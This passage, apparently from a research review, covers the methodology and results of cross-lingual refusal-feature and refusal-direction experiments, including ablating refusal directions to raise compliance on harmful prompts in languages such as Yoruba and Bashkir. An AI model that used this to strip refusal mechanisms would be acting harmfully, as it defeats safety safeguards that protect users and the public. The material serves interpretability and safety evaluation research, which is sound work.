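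Only the photograph of the assault tests whether a feature learned from text responds to harm that reaches the model through its image encoder. With the scam email, the feature could be responding to the text alone and not to the picture of the lake. The email still needs to be paired with a picture, because any image can shift the activations. A photograph of a written threat needs its own category, because the harm is in words but the model receives them as pixels.

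The banknote prompt requires four combinations. Suppose a feature has strength 3.0 on banknotes with the printing question, 0.5 on banknotes with "What is this?", 0.4 on party invitations with the printing question, and 0.2 on party invitations with "What is this?". The part that neither the picture nor the question accounts for alone is

3.0 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.3

If the strengths had been 3.0, 2.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the result would have been 0, and the feature would have been responding to banknotes. The researcher should then also run the intervention on all four combinations, because raising a refusal feature may make the model refuse to discuss party invitations.

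### Choosing the layer

The same feature direction can do different things at different depths, and causal maps of multilingual generation may help explain why. Qian and Scherrer looked for passages that a model translated well for one language pair but badly for another, such as Hindi to English and Kashmiri to English. They copied the activation at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time, and let the model continue. As a control, they copied the activation from an unrelated passage. If the unrelated activation works just as well, the activation from the good run can't be supplying the content of the passage.

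In Gemma 3 4B, copying from a run that translated into English began to switch the output to English at about layer 16, whether the run used the right passage or an unrelated one. The passage began to matter at layer 17, where accuracy on a multiple-choice reading test with the right passage rose to 71%, from 22% at layer 16. With the unrelated passage, accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. The choice between two closely related languages, such as Norwegian and Swedish, was settled only around layer 24. The order was the same in the other two models.

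| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Content available | Specific language settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

For a refusal test, this suggests that intervening on the last token in the middle of the network can still affect what the model says, while a very late intervention may mostly affect wording or language. Intervening in the middle layers may also switch a Hindi answer into English. A model that refuses more readily in English would then refuse more often, even if the feature had no effect on refusal in Hindi. However, Qian and Scherrer changed only the last token, so the content may be available earlier at other positions. They also used models without chat training and did not look for the point at which a model decides to refuse.

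Other studies of language features disagree about the best depth. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) shifted English text into four other languages most effectively by intervening in the middle to late layers. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) tested every layer of a Gemma 3 model on a multilingual reasoning task and got nearly the same average gain from layer 6 (13.9 points) as from the final layer (13.4). *Multilingual Steering by Design* tries to choose the depth without a search. It computes a vector for each language and picks the depth where one shared pattern accounts for half the variation between these vectors, which gives layers near 14 and 23 for Gemma 2 9B.

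None of these rules was built for refusal. The practical approach is to choose the layer using English refusal data and then keep both the layer and the feature fixed. Repeating the search in Hindi over 30 layers gives the researcher 30 chances to find an effect by luck. If intervening at the fixed layer has no effect in Hindi, a search there is still worth running, but any layer it finds needs to be confirmed on new prompts.

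### Choosing the strength

Let the refusal feature average 4 on the English prompts and 1.5 on their Hindi translations. The same instruction then delivers different doses:

| Intervention | Change in English | Change in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp to 8 | +4 | +6.5 |
| Ablate | −4 | −1.5 |
| Double | +4 | +1.5 |
| Add 4 units of the direction | +4 | +4 |

Clamping can make partial transfer look complete. Suppose each added unit of activation raises the refusal rate by 5 percentage points in English but only 3 in Hindi. If clamping the feature to 8 adds 4 units in English and 6.5 in Hindi, refusals rise by 20 points in English and 19.5 in Hindi. The results are almost identical, although the effect per unit is 40% weaker in Hindi.

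Ablating a feature can hide its transfer to another language. Suppose now that each unit is worth 5 points in both languages. Removing the feature lowers refusals by 20 points in English and 7.5 in Hindi. On 40 Hindi prompts, that is a difference of three answers, which a researcher could easily dismiss as noise. Even a clearly measured drop of 7.5 points would not show that later layers respond to the direction less in Hindi.

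Adding the same amount to a feature in each language can still leave it at different final values. Adding 4, for example, raises the feature to 8 in English but only 5.5 in Hindi. If the model starts to refuse only above 6, the feature will seem not to cause refusals in Hindi, even though adding 5 would have caused them. Activations may also differ in length between languages, and more so between words and image patches. Later layers usually rescale an activation before using it, so adding 4 has a larger effect on a vector of length 50 than on one of length 100.

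Real gaps of this kind are smaller on average than the one in the invented example. Sin and colleagues found that activations in the group with less training data were 26% lower at layer 6 of Gemma 2 and 20% lower at layer 25. These are averages over many features, and a single feature can differ far more. A feature's strength can also vary between prompts. A Hindi mean of 1.5 could come from a strength of 3 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half, where ablation would do nothing.

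Some common methods vary the strength of the intervention across languages in ways that are easy to miss. Arad and colleagues raise a feature by a multiple of the strongest activation on the prompt, so the intervention is weaker in languages with weaker activations. *Multilingual Steering by Design* uses one coefficient for all languages, but multiplies it by a difference vector whose length can vary by language.

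The researcher should therefore record the feature's natural strength in each language, test a series of doses rather than one, and plot the refusal rate against the number of units actually added. They can then compare the languages at equal doses and at equal final strengths. The series has to extend far enough, because in *Look Before You Steer*, 2.7% of features at one layer and 46% at a deeper one did not respond anywhere in the tested range. It should also include moderate doses, because Nguyen and colleagues found that the benefit of their translation feature typically peaked at two to three times its natural strength, then levelled off or reversed. If the Hindi dose lies beyond the peak and the English dose does not, a shared feature will look like one that works only in English.

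Even when the intervention is equally strong in each language, the sizes of its effects aren't directly comparable if the languages start from different baselines. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), which intervenes on attention heads during translation, therefore mainly checks whether an effect has the same sign across language pairs.

### Accounting for reconstruction error

The clamping formula given earlier, x′ = x + (c − f) d, leaves the SAE's reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, in place. Some implementations pass only the edited reconstruction to the next layer. In that case

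x′ = x̂ + (c − f) d = x + (c − f) d − e

and the model undergoes two changes at once, the clamp and the loss of e. Arad and colleagues steer this way. *Multilingual Steering by Design* adds the error back, and Chou and colleagues get the same result by adding only the decoded change to the original activation.

Where the error is lost, the experiment needs a baseline run that passes x̂ onward with no feature changed. These invented refusal rates on harmless requests show why:

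| Run | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 10% | 10% |
| Reconstruction, feature unchanged | 12% | 30% |
| Reconstruction, feature raised | 40% | 40% |

The feature adds 30 points in both languages when measured against the unmodified model, but 28 in English and only 10 in Hindi when measured against the reconstruction. Most of the Hindi effect therefore came from the SAE damaging the activation, as an English-trained SAE may well do on Hindi text. When the implementation keeps the reconstruction error, the baseline run should reproduce the unmodified model exactly, so it is a useful check for coding mistakes.

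The size of the error varies widely between SAEs. Qian and Scherrer measured fidelity as 1 − (length of e ÷ length of x) at the last token of the prompt, where 1 means a perfect reconstruction. Fidelity was 0.90 to 0.96 for Gemma 3, 0.45 to 0.73 for Qwen3.5 and 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama 3.1, where the error was up to 74% as long as the activation.

Keeping the error e protects the model from damage, but the intervention still can't change the part of the activation that e contains. If much of what drives refusal in Hindi lies in e, ablating any feature in the dictionary will leave that part unchanged. Qian and Scherrer judged fidelity on Llama too low to test whether SAE features could switch the output to English. In Gemma, where fidelity was high, the features they chose failed to switch it, although copying whole activations succeeded in 76% to 97% of cases. A researcher should therefore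 report fidelity separately for English, Hindi and image positions, and treat a null result as informative only where fidelity is high.

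## Measuring the effect and ruling out false transfer

The researcher fixes the feature, prompts, layer and dose, then runs the model with and without the intervention and compares the answers. Counting refusals isn't enough to show that the feature transfers. If ablating an English refusal feature makes the model write broken Hindi, refusals in Hindi will fall even though the intervention has only damaged the model.

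### What to record for each answer

A grader, usually another language model, should sort the answers into refusals, real answers and unusable text. If it has only two categories, it will miscount unusable text as one or the other. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, computes the compliance rate as one minus the refusal rate, so gibberish that the grader doesn't recognise as a refusal counts as compliance. A grader that only checks answers for harmful content counts gibberish as safe instead.

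Unusable answers are far more common in some languages than in others. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o marked 94 of 311 Swahili answers from a Llama 3 model as invalid, but none of the 314 English ones. A Claude model grading the same answers marked 71 of the Swahili answers as invalid and none of the English ones.

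*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) gave ten models harmful requests along with web pages that would help to carry them out, then examined answers that a grader had called harmless. When the four smallest models had to answer in Igbo or Swahili, only 17.9% of the sampled harmless answers were refusals. In another 79.2%, the model blamed the language or failed to give a usable answer. The 79.2% drops to 62.5% if vague answers, which may be deliberate, don't count as failures. Another language model sorted the answers, and no person checked the results.

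A separate test of understanding helps explain such results. Nawal and colleagues asked the models to summarise each request in English. The four small models identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but of only 10.0% to 48.4% in the four languages with the least web text. When requests for copyrighted text were excluded, the models gave harmful answers to understood requests about as often in those languages as in English (71.0% against 67.9%). On requests they did not understand, the rate was ten points lower than in English. A researcher can run the same test with and without the intervention to see whether the intervention changed how the model responds to requests or stopped the model from understanding them.

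Harmfulness needs a separate score from refusal, because a model can decline and still give useful details, or agree and write nothing useful. It is also harder to grade. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared two graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the pilot, kappa was about 0.95 for refusal on both models tested, but 0.47 and 0.21 for harmful content. In the main experiment it was 0.95 and 0.88. Switching graders in the pilot raised the share of harmful answers from one model from 6.4% to 17.4%, but a difference between two ways of writing the prompts only moved from 11.5 points to 9.9. The change caused by an intervention may therefore be more trustworthy than the rate measured with or without it, as long as the same grader scores both runs.

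The researcher should also record the language of each answer. When Nawal and colleagues wrote the requests in Igbo or Swahili, the four small models answered in English 71.0% of the time. The answer's language can affect how harmful the answer is. In four commercial models, requiring an answer in Chinese or Hindi instead of English raised the share of harmful answers by 12.3 percentage points for the same request and web page. An intervention that switches the output language could therefore distort the harm score as well as the refusal rate. It is better to report the result both for all answers and for those in the prompt's language than only to drop the answers that switched, because the intervention itself determines which answers remain.

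Finally, the researcher needs to measure ordinary performance in the target language, using harmless requests, factual questions and arithmetic. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), clamping one feature made a model refuse 97% of unsafe prompts, but also 65% of safe ones, and stronger clamping lowered its benchmark scores. English benchmarks aren't enough for a test in Hindi, because the same intervention may do more damage there.

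### Grading answers in several languages

Graders are less reliable in some languages than in others. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) had native speakers check a model's refusal labels in five Indian languages. Agreement (kappa) was 0.85 to 0.91 in four of them and 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a grading error. Two models refused an English request about faking a brand's spokesperson in an advertisement, but both answered the Telugu version, in English, and one gave step-by-step instructions. The grader accepted that answer because it ended with a short section on ethics.

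A common remedy is to translate every answer into English and grade the translation. This can add errors, which differ by language. Nawal and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the same answers twice, once in the original language and once in machine translation.

| Language of the answer | Answers | Same label both times | Graded harmful in the original | Graded harmful in translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
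| Igbo | 163 | 72.4% | 46.6% | 57.1% |
| Swahili | 148 | 83.1% | 51.4% | 58.8% |
| Lao | 75 | 82.7% | 49.3% | 58.7% |
| Haitian Creole | 76 | 94.7% | 48.7% | 51.3% |

In the original languages, the Haitian Creole answers look slightly more harmful than the Igbo ones. In translation, the Igbo answers look more harmful by almost six points, though no model has changed its behaviour. Nawal and colleagues chose these samples to test the grader, so the rates don't measure how harmful the models are. It is also unclear which label is right when the grader labels an answer and its translation differently. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) found that 6.7% of the prompts a grader labelled harmful in English were labelled benign after translation. However, the same grader matched the original labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts,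 and without human labels its errors can't be separated from the translator's.

A constant translation error would cancel out when the researcher subtracts the rate before the intervention from the rate after it. But an intervention that damages the model's Hindi also changes the text being translated, which can lead to more translation errors. If translation makes 2 of 100 normal answers and 15 of 100 damaged ones look harmful, the intervention will appear to have an effect of 13 percentage points even if it caused no harmful answers. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) reports that safety-trained models sometimes refuse to translate harmful text, so some data may also be missing.

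Averages can remain stable despite these problems. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measured the burden safety training places on users in each language, then translated every answer into English and graded it again. The measured burden changed by at most 0.07 and by almost nothing on average, but individual scores matched less closely, with a correlation of about 0.8 between the two rounds. A sensible approach is to grade both the original and the translation, and to have speakers of the language label a sample from each run without knowing which run an answer came from.

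### Correcting for limited room

An intervention that removes refusals can't do much in a language where the model seldom refuses. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the change in the compliance rate by the largest increase that was possible:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Suppose ablating a refusal feature raises compliance from 5% to 81% in English and from 60% to 92% in Swahili. The raw changes are 76 and 32 points. Dividing each change by the refusal rate before ablation gives corrected effects of 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.8 and 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.8, so the ablation removed four fifths of the original refusals in both languages.

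The correction becomes unstable when the starting rate is close to 1, because very few refused prompts are left to measure. With 100 prompts in each case:

| Compliance before | Prompts still refused | Change in Δ from one prompt | Δ if compliance falls by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| 60% | 40 | 0.03 | −0.13 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| 98% | 2 | 0.50 | −2.50 |

When the starting compliance rate is 98%, a single answer can decide whether the intervention appears to remove none of the refusals or half of them. A small drop in compliance also gives a large negative Δ, such as the −1.30 that Ivanova reports for a language where compliance fell from 88% to 72%. Researchers should therefore report Δ alongside the number of prompts refused before the intervention. Getting 50 such refusals at a starting compliance rate of 98% requires 2,500 prompts.

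It is often easier to test whether an intervention increases refusals, because a model that answers 98% of harmful requests has plenty of room to refuse more. Putting refusal rates into the same formula gives the share of compliant answers that the intervention turned into refusals. If compliance falls from 98% to 49%, that share is 0.5.

The correction also assumes that the remaining refusals are equally easy to remove in both languages. The 40 prompts that the model still refuses in Swahili may be the ones it refuses most firmly. The same Δ would then require a stronger effect in Swahili than in English.

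### How closer checks reversed a result

*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, July 2026) gives the best evidence that such checks can change a conclusion. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Gemma 2 on harmful prompts, most of which the models normally refuse. It compared ablating SAE features linked to refusal with steering along a difference-of-means refusal direction, to see whether ablation produces more harmful answers when both methods change the activations by the same amount. The errors it found could all produce false evidence of transfer, although it doesn't compare languages.

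Luo and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if Llama Guard, a safety grader, rated it unsafe and it passed an automatic coherence check. When they ablated the largest set of features in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, only 31% of the answers were coherent. In a small audit, one person read 30 answers that Llama Guard had rated unsafe but that had failed the coherence check. All 30 were degenerate text with no meaningful harmful content. The same person judged 25 of 30 answers to be harmful when they had been rated unsafe and had passed the check. The coherence check uses measures such as answer length, variety of words and share of letters, so it would need new thresholds for Hindi or Japanese.

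The coherence check missed some answers that did not do what the request asked. In the smallest Gemma model, Llama Guard and the check together gave a harmful-answer rate of 47.7% after one ablation, while a second grader, which judges whether an answer does what the request asked, gave 0.8%. For steering along the refusal direction in the same model, the two graders gave 42.3% and 36.3%, so they diverged mainly on the SAE interventions. The prompts are an unlikely cause of the gap, because the graders agreed closely on Llama 3.1, at 35.5% and 34.7%, with prompts from the same source. In the smallest Gemma model, ablating features also left accuracy on arithmetic problems 44 to 50 points lower than steering did.

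Luo and colleagues first compared SAE ablation with steering along the refusal direction by matching the total change each made to the activations. But the ablation acted in one layer and the steering in all of them. If one method makes ten units of change in a single layer and the other spreads ten units over ten layers, the totals are equal but the methods differ in strength at every layer. The researchers therefore reran the comparison with steering only in the SAE's layer. In a third version, they also used only the part of the refusal direction that could be built from the ablated features' directions. The table gives the rate of harmful answers under SAE ablation minus the rate under steering, in percentage points, for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

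| Steering along the refusal direction | Small change to activations | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In all layers | +9.4 | +10.4 | +6.6 |
| In the SAE's layer only | −3.4 | −5.8 | −28.6 |
| In the SAE's layer, limited to the features' directions | −0.6 | −3.7 | −20.4 |

The apparent advantage of SAE features disappeared when both methods acted in the same layer. All the differences except −0.6 are statistically significant, and the second grader ranked the methods in the same order. SAE ablation kept a large lead on Llama 3.1 and the largest Gemma model, but there it was compared only with steering in all layers, so a same-layer comparison could reverse that lead too. Luo and colleagues still describe ablating features as the more precise way to remove a behaviour, which contradicts their same-layer result on the 9-billion-parameter model.

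A test of transfer can go wrong in the same way. If a researcher compares an English feature that acts in one layer with a Hindi direction that acts in every layer, the difference in layers makes it hard to tell whether the source language affected the result.

### Controls

Steering with random features tests whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. *REINS* uses random features as its negative control. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a random feature brought refusals close to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. Researchers who believed it was a harm feature could easily have taken the drop in refusals as proof that they were right.

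The random features have to change the activations by as much as the selected ones. Matching their number isn't enough, because many features are inactive on any given token. In the largest Gemma model, Luo and colleagues ablated equal numbers of random and selected features, and ablating the random ones had almost no effect on refusal. But it also changed the activations by less than a tenth as much, which weakens the comparison. In the 9-billion-parameter model, random features produced harmful answers to only 1.5% of prompts, but in another test they cut arithmetic accuracy from 70% to 38%. Measuring only harmful answers would have missed this damage. It is best to test many random sets in each language and check whether the selected feature's effect lies outside their range.

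Random features are a weak control because they are usually less active than a harm feature and less likely to recur across languages. A stricter control uses features that are active as often and as strongly as the harm feature in both English and Hindi, but were not chosen for their effect on refusal. In Nguyen and colleagues' translation tests, the 21 other recurring features in each model serve this purpose. If features like these change refusals as much as the harm feature does, the effect comes from disturbing commonly active features in general. For images, the control features should act on the same patches as the harm feature.

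A feature found in Hindi, with the same method and number of examples, shows whether the test can detect an effect in Hindi. If the Hindi feature works and the English one does not, that is evidence against transfer. If neither works, the cause may be the dictionary, the grader or the model's weak refusal in Hindi. Ivanova ran this control with directions, and in the two languages where the model hardly refused, even a direction found in that language did not increase compliance. Such a failure is hard to interpret because a model that seldom refuses produces few refusals from which to find a feature.

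Testing a series of doses also helps separate a specific effect from general damage. As Luo and colleagues ablated more features in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rate of harmful answers rose to 22%, then fell to 9% as the text broke down. If refusals in Hindi change only at strengths where the text also breaks down, the result isn't evidence of transfer.

The researcher should also test both raising and lowering the feature, as Nguyen and colleagues did, because general damage tends to push refusals the same way in both cases. The side effects can still differ between the two. On the same Gemma model, Luo and colleagues strengthened refusal until the share of harmful answers fell from 91% to 30%. Doing this by raising SAE features lowered arithmetic accuracy by 19 points, while adding the refusal direction lowered it by only 3.

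### Comparing the effect between languages

Suppose a feature raises refusals by 20 points in English, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 30, and by 12 points in Hindi, with an interval from 2 to 22. Neither interval includes zero, so both effects are statistically significant, but they aren't necessarily equal. If the two estimates are independent, the difference of 8 points has an interval from about −6 to 22, so the effects could be the same or the English one could be far larger.

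Nor does a significant effect in English and a non-significant one in Hindi show that the languages differ. The Hindi test may simply have used too few prompts. In either case the researcher has to test the difference itself. With the same requests in both languages, each request i gives one value:

Dᵢ = (refused after − refused before, in English) − (refused after − refused before, in Hindi)

Each term in the brackets is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Dᵢ is 1 if the intervention makes the model start refusing a request only in English, and 0 if it does so in both languages. The average of Dᵢ is the difference between the effects in the two languages. To get an interval, the researcher draws requests at random with replacement, recomputes the average, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. All answers to the same request have to stay together in each draw,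 because they are not independent.

Zhou and colleagues tested differences in this way for another question. They took harmful requests in English and translated either the instruction (such as "Write a script") or the harmful content. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 5.3 points more often when the instruction was translated than when the content was, in both Spanish and Chinese. The difference between the languages was 0.0, but its interval ran from −4.9 to 5.4, and they don't claim that the effects are equal. On a DeepSeek model, the effect was 5.3 points in Spanish and −0.5 in Chinese. The 5.8-point difference (interval 2.1 to 9.5) stayed significant after a correction for testing several contrasts, but the Spanish effect alone did not.

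To claim that effects are equal, a researcher has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. With a margin of 5 points, the Gemini result would narrowly fail this test. The researcher also has to choose the scale in advance. In the invented Swahili example, the effects differ by 44 points in raw compliance but not at all after correcting for limited room.

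### What each pattern of results supports

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that two models can fit the same observed activations and still respond differently to an intervention, so the table combines co-activation with both interventions. It covers a single SAE feature that already affects behaviour in English, and the target is another language or a set of images. Co-activation again compares harmful inputs with matched harmless ones. "Yes" for an intervention means an effect of the same kind as in English that passes the controls. "No" means that the interval excludes any effect large enough to matter, so a wide interval around zero does not count as a "no".

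| Co-activation | Clamping effect in target | Ablation effect in target | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Causal transfer. The model relies on the feature in the target, and raising it changes behaviour as in English. Whether it represents harm or only refusal remains open. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Later layers can respond to the feature's direction, but the behaviour doesn't depend on the feature. Its natural strength may be too low, or other features may replace it. |
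| Yes | No | Yes | The behaviour depends on the feature, but raising it adds nothing. The behaviour may already be at its limit, or the clamp may be too strong. |
| Yes | No | No | Shared activation without causal transfer, provided that the SAE reconstructs the target's activations well and a feature found in the target does have an effect. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The feature affects behaviour in the target but doesn't separate harmful from harmless inputs there. If it is never active, the ablation result points to an error, such as lost reconstruction error. |
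| No | Yes | No | Later layers can respond to the direction if a researcher forces it on. There is no evidence that the model uses it this way in the target. |
| No | No | Yes | The model may need the feature for something other than harm. If the feature is never active, an error in the experiment is more likely. |
| No | No | No | No transfer of this feature. Another feature may do the same work in the target. |

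## Refusal directions taken from English and tested in other languages

The most complete tests of causal transfer between languages use difference-of-means directions instead of SAE features. Researchers had already found that removing one direction from a chat model's activations is enough to stop it refusing harmful requests in English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether the English direction also controls refusal in other languages. It did in almost every language they tried. The partial exception was Yoruba, the language in which the models refused least to begin with. Later studies have concentrated on languages like it.

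### One English direction in fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues took harmful English prompts from three public test collections and harmless ones from a set of ordinary instructions, then used Google Translate to translate them all into 13 more languages. Their collection, PolyRefuse, has 572 harmful test prompts per language. They computed difference-of-means directions from separate training prompts at many places in the network, and kept the one whose removal reduced refusals most without much disturbing the model's other predictions. They chose the English direction using English prompts alone. They then removed or added the direction while models from four families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi) answered the test prompts. WildGuard, a safety grader, classified the answers as refusals or compliance, after translation into English where necessary.

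Before any intervention, Gemma 2 9B answered 0.4% of the harmful requests in English, at most 7.9% in each of twelve other languages, and 56.6% in Yoruba. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B answered 82.9% and Qwen2.5 7B answered 74.0%.

Removing the English direction raised compliance steeply across languages and models. In Gemma, compliance in Yoruba rose from 57% to 87%, a smaller increase than in most languages because Gemma already complied more often in Yoruba. To correct for this, the effect can be measured as the share of refusals that disappeared. Gemma had refused about 248 of the 572 Yoruba prompts, and about 174 of those refusals disappeared, giving an effect of 0.70. Adding the direction reduced Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba, where just over half of its compliant answers became refusals.

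A compliant answer isn't always harmful. In one of the paper's Korean examples, the user asks for a campaign to shame overweight people. After the removal, Gemma no longer refuses, but the campaign it plans encourages people to feel good about their bodies. According to Wang and colleagues, such cases are a fairly small share of the compliant answers.

The controls are more limited than the main results. In English, removing the chosen direction from Llama 3.1 8B cut refusals from 99% to 2% and barely changed its scores on general benchmarks. Removing two other directions left refusals at 100% and 55%, and lowered the benchmark scores more. The paper calls these two directions random, but they are rejected candidates from the same method, and the comparison covers only English. The tests that added the direction used only harmful prompts, so a model that refused everything would have scored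 just as well.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured refusals of harmful and harmless Yoruba prompts on an extended version of PolyRefuse. Gemma 2 9B refused 66.6% of the harmful prompts and 30.4% of the harmless ones. Qwen2.5 7B refused 43.5% of the harmful prompts and 39.8% of the harmless ones, so most of its refusals in Yoruba seem to have little to do with harm. An intervention that removes such refusals may be acting on a general reluctance to answer in Yoruba. The study also used a different grader from Wang and colleagues, and its starting refusal rate for Gemma in Yoruba is 23 points higher than theirs. That gap is not much smaller than the 30-point effect of adding or removing the English direction.

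### Directions from languages other than English

If refusal works the same way in every language, directions taken from other languages should work as well as those taken from English. Wang and colleagues tested this by taking directions from German, Chinese and Thai and removing each one separately from three models. Whichever language the direction came from, compliance approached or exceeded 90% in all the languages where the models had refused reliably. In Gemma, compliance in Yoruba rose from about 58% to over 90%. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well.

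The Yoruba direction transferred poorly to most languages, though somewhat better in Gemma, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba. The method may be part of the reason, because it discards harmful training prompts that the model is inclined to answer. In a language where the model answers most harmful requests, few examples of refusal may remain.

The success of German, Chinese and Thai as source languages is strong evidence of causal transfer, but it is consistent with two explanations. The models may have a refusal mechanism that belongs to no particular language, or they may convert requests into something close to English internally, with refusal triggered at that stage. In the second case, a direction taken from Thai prompts would still work on English ones, because the model would handle both through the same English-centred process.

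### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the original set, meaning it has little text and few tools for training models. Ivanova later added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik to PolyRefuse and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5 14B. The table gives the compliance rate for each combination of source and target. The last row is calculated from the starting rates and the 572 test prompts.

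| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |
| *Prompts refused at the start* | *544* | *431* | *69* | *46* |

In Belarusian, the English direction does what it does in German or Chinese. In Bashkir the raw change is only 9.8 points, but the corrected effect is large:

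(97.7 − 87.9) / (100 − 87.9) = 9.8 / 12.1 = 0.81

This figure comes from a net change of only about 56 answers. The model refused about 69 of the 572 Bashkir prompts before the removal and about 13 after it. The 95% interval for the compliance rate after removal runs from 96.5% to 98.8%, which alone puts the corrected effect between 0.71 and 0.90. Uncertainty about the starting rate would widen that range.

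Adding the English direction leaves far more room to see an effect, because the model otherwise refuses very little in these languages. Compliance fell to 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. In Bashkir, about 268 of roughly 503 compliant answers became refusals. That is 53%, the same share as in Tajik and close to the 52% for Yoruba in Gemma. These effects are large, but Ivanova doesn't report what the same addition does to harmless prompts.

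The directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik did much worse. Removing the Bashkir direction raised compliance in English by only one point, even though the model had refused 544 English prompts before the removal. In Bashkir, the removal produced about 90 more refusals. Removing a refusal direction should reduce refusals, so the vector may reflect some other difference between the two sets of prompts.

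Ivanova concludes that directions from strongly misaligned languages (those where the model answers most harmful requests) fail to change refusal reliably in any language tested. That conclusion is too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9% (interval 68.2% to 75.5%), eliminating about 270 of 431 refusals. In English, it eliminated about 162 of 544. The Tajik direction looks ineffective only in Bashkir and Tajik itself, where the model already refused almost no requests.

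All of these results come from one model. The prompts are machine translations, and Ivanova checked them knowing Russian, Turkish and Persian but without being a native speaker of any of the three languages. The check was weakest for Bashkir, where some requests may have lost their harmful meaning. That would make the model look less safe in Bashkir than it is.

### Similar geometry and shared behaviour

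Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to refusal directions being nearly parallel across languages. The directions they compared had high cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. If the German and English directions are almost the same vector, removing one removes most of the other.

In Qwen2.5 14B, the Belarusian direction is also close to the English one, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions are nearly at right angles to it where the method extracts them, with a cosine of about −0.01 for Bashkir. Removing the English direction still eliminated most refusals in Bashkir, and removing the Tajik direction raised English compliance from 4.9% to 33.2%. On the geometric account, both removals should have had little effect.

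The way the directions are calculated helps to explain the mismatch. Let r be the English direction, with length one, and v the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless Bashkir prompts. Then

v · r = (harmful mean along r) − (harmless mean along r)

If both means are 5, v · r is 0 and the cosine is 0. The subtraction cancels the component that both sets share, but removing r still takes away 5 units per prompt on average. A low cosine therefore shows only that the direction doesn't separate harmful Bashkir prompts from harmless ones at that depth, and the direction may still be present in both. If the model's few Bashkir refusals depend on the shared component, they may not be specific to harm.

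Ivanova found that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do line up with the English one, but at depths in the network that the original comparison missed. An intervention that acts throughout the network could still reach those depths.

Geometric similarity is useful for deciding which languages to test first. If it conflicts with a behavioural result that has passed the controls, the behavioural result is the one that counts as evidence about causal transfer.

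### Weak separation and shared later processing

The models' refusals might fail in some languages because harmful and harmless prompts look too much alike inside the network. Wang and colleagues and Ivanova both measure this with the silhouette score. For each prompt, a is its average distance to the other prompts in its own group, and b is its average distance to the prompts in the other group:

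s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

A prompt with a = 4 and b = 8 scores 0.5. If b is 4.2 instead, the score is about 0.05. The average over all prompts is near 1 when the groups are far apart and near 0 when they overlap.

In Qwen2.5 14B, the score is 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. The languages rank in almost the same order for refusal. The pattern is much less consistent in the three models that Wang and colleagues measured. Each cell gives the silhouette score, followed by the compliance rate before any intervention.

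| Model | English | German | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50; 1.9% | 0.22; 3.5% | 0.24; 10.0% | 0.32; 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39; 9.6% | 0.24; 13.5% | 0.21; 21.0% | 0.29; 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31; 0.4% | 0.29; 1.4% | 0.28; 4.5% | 0.23; 56.6% |

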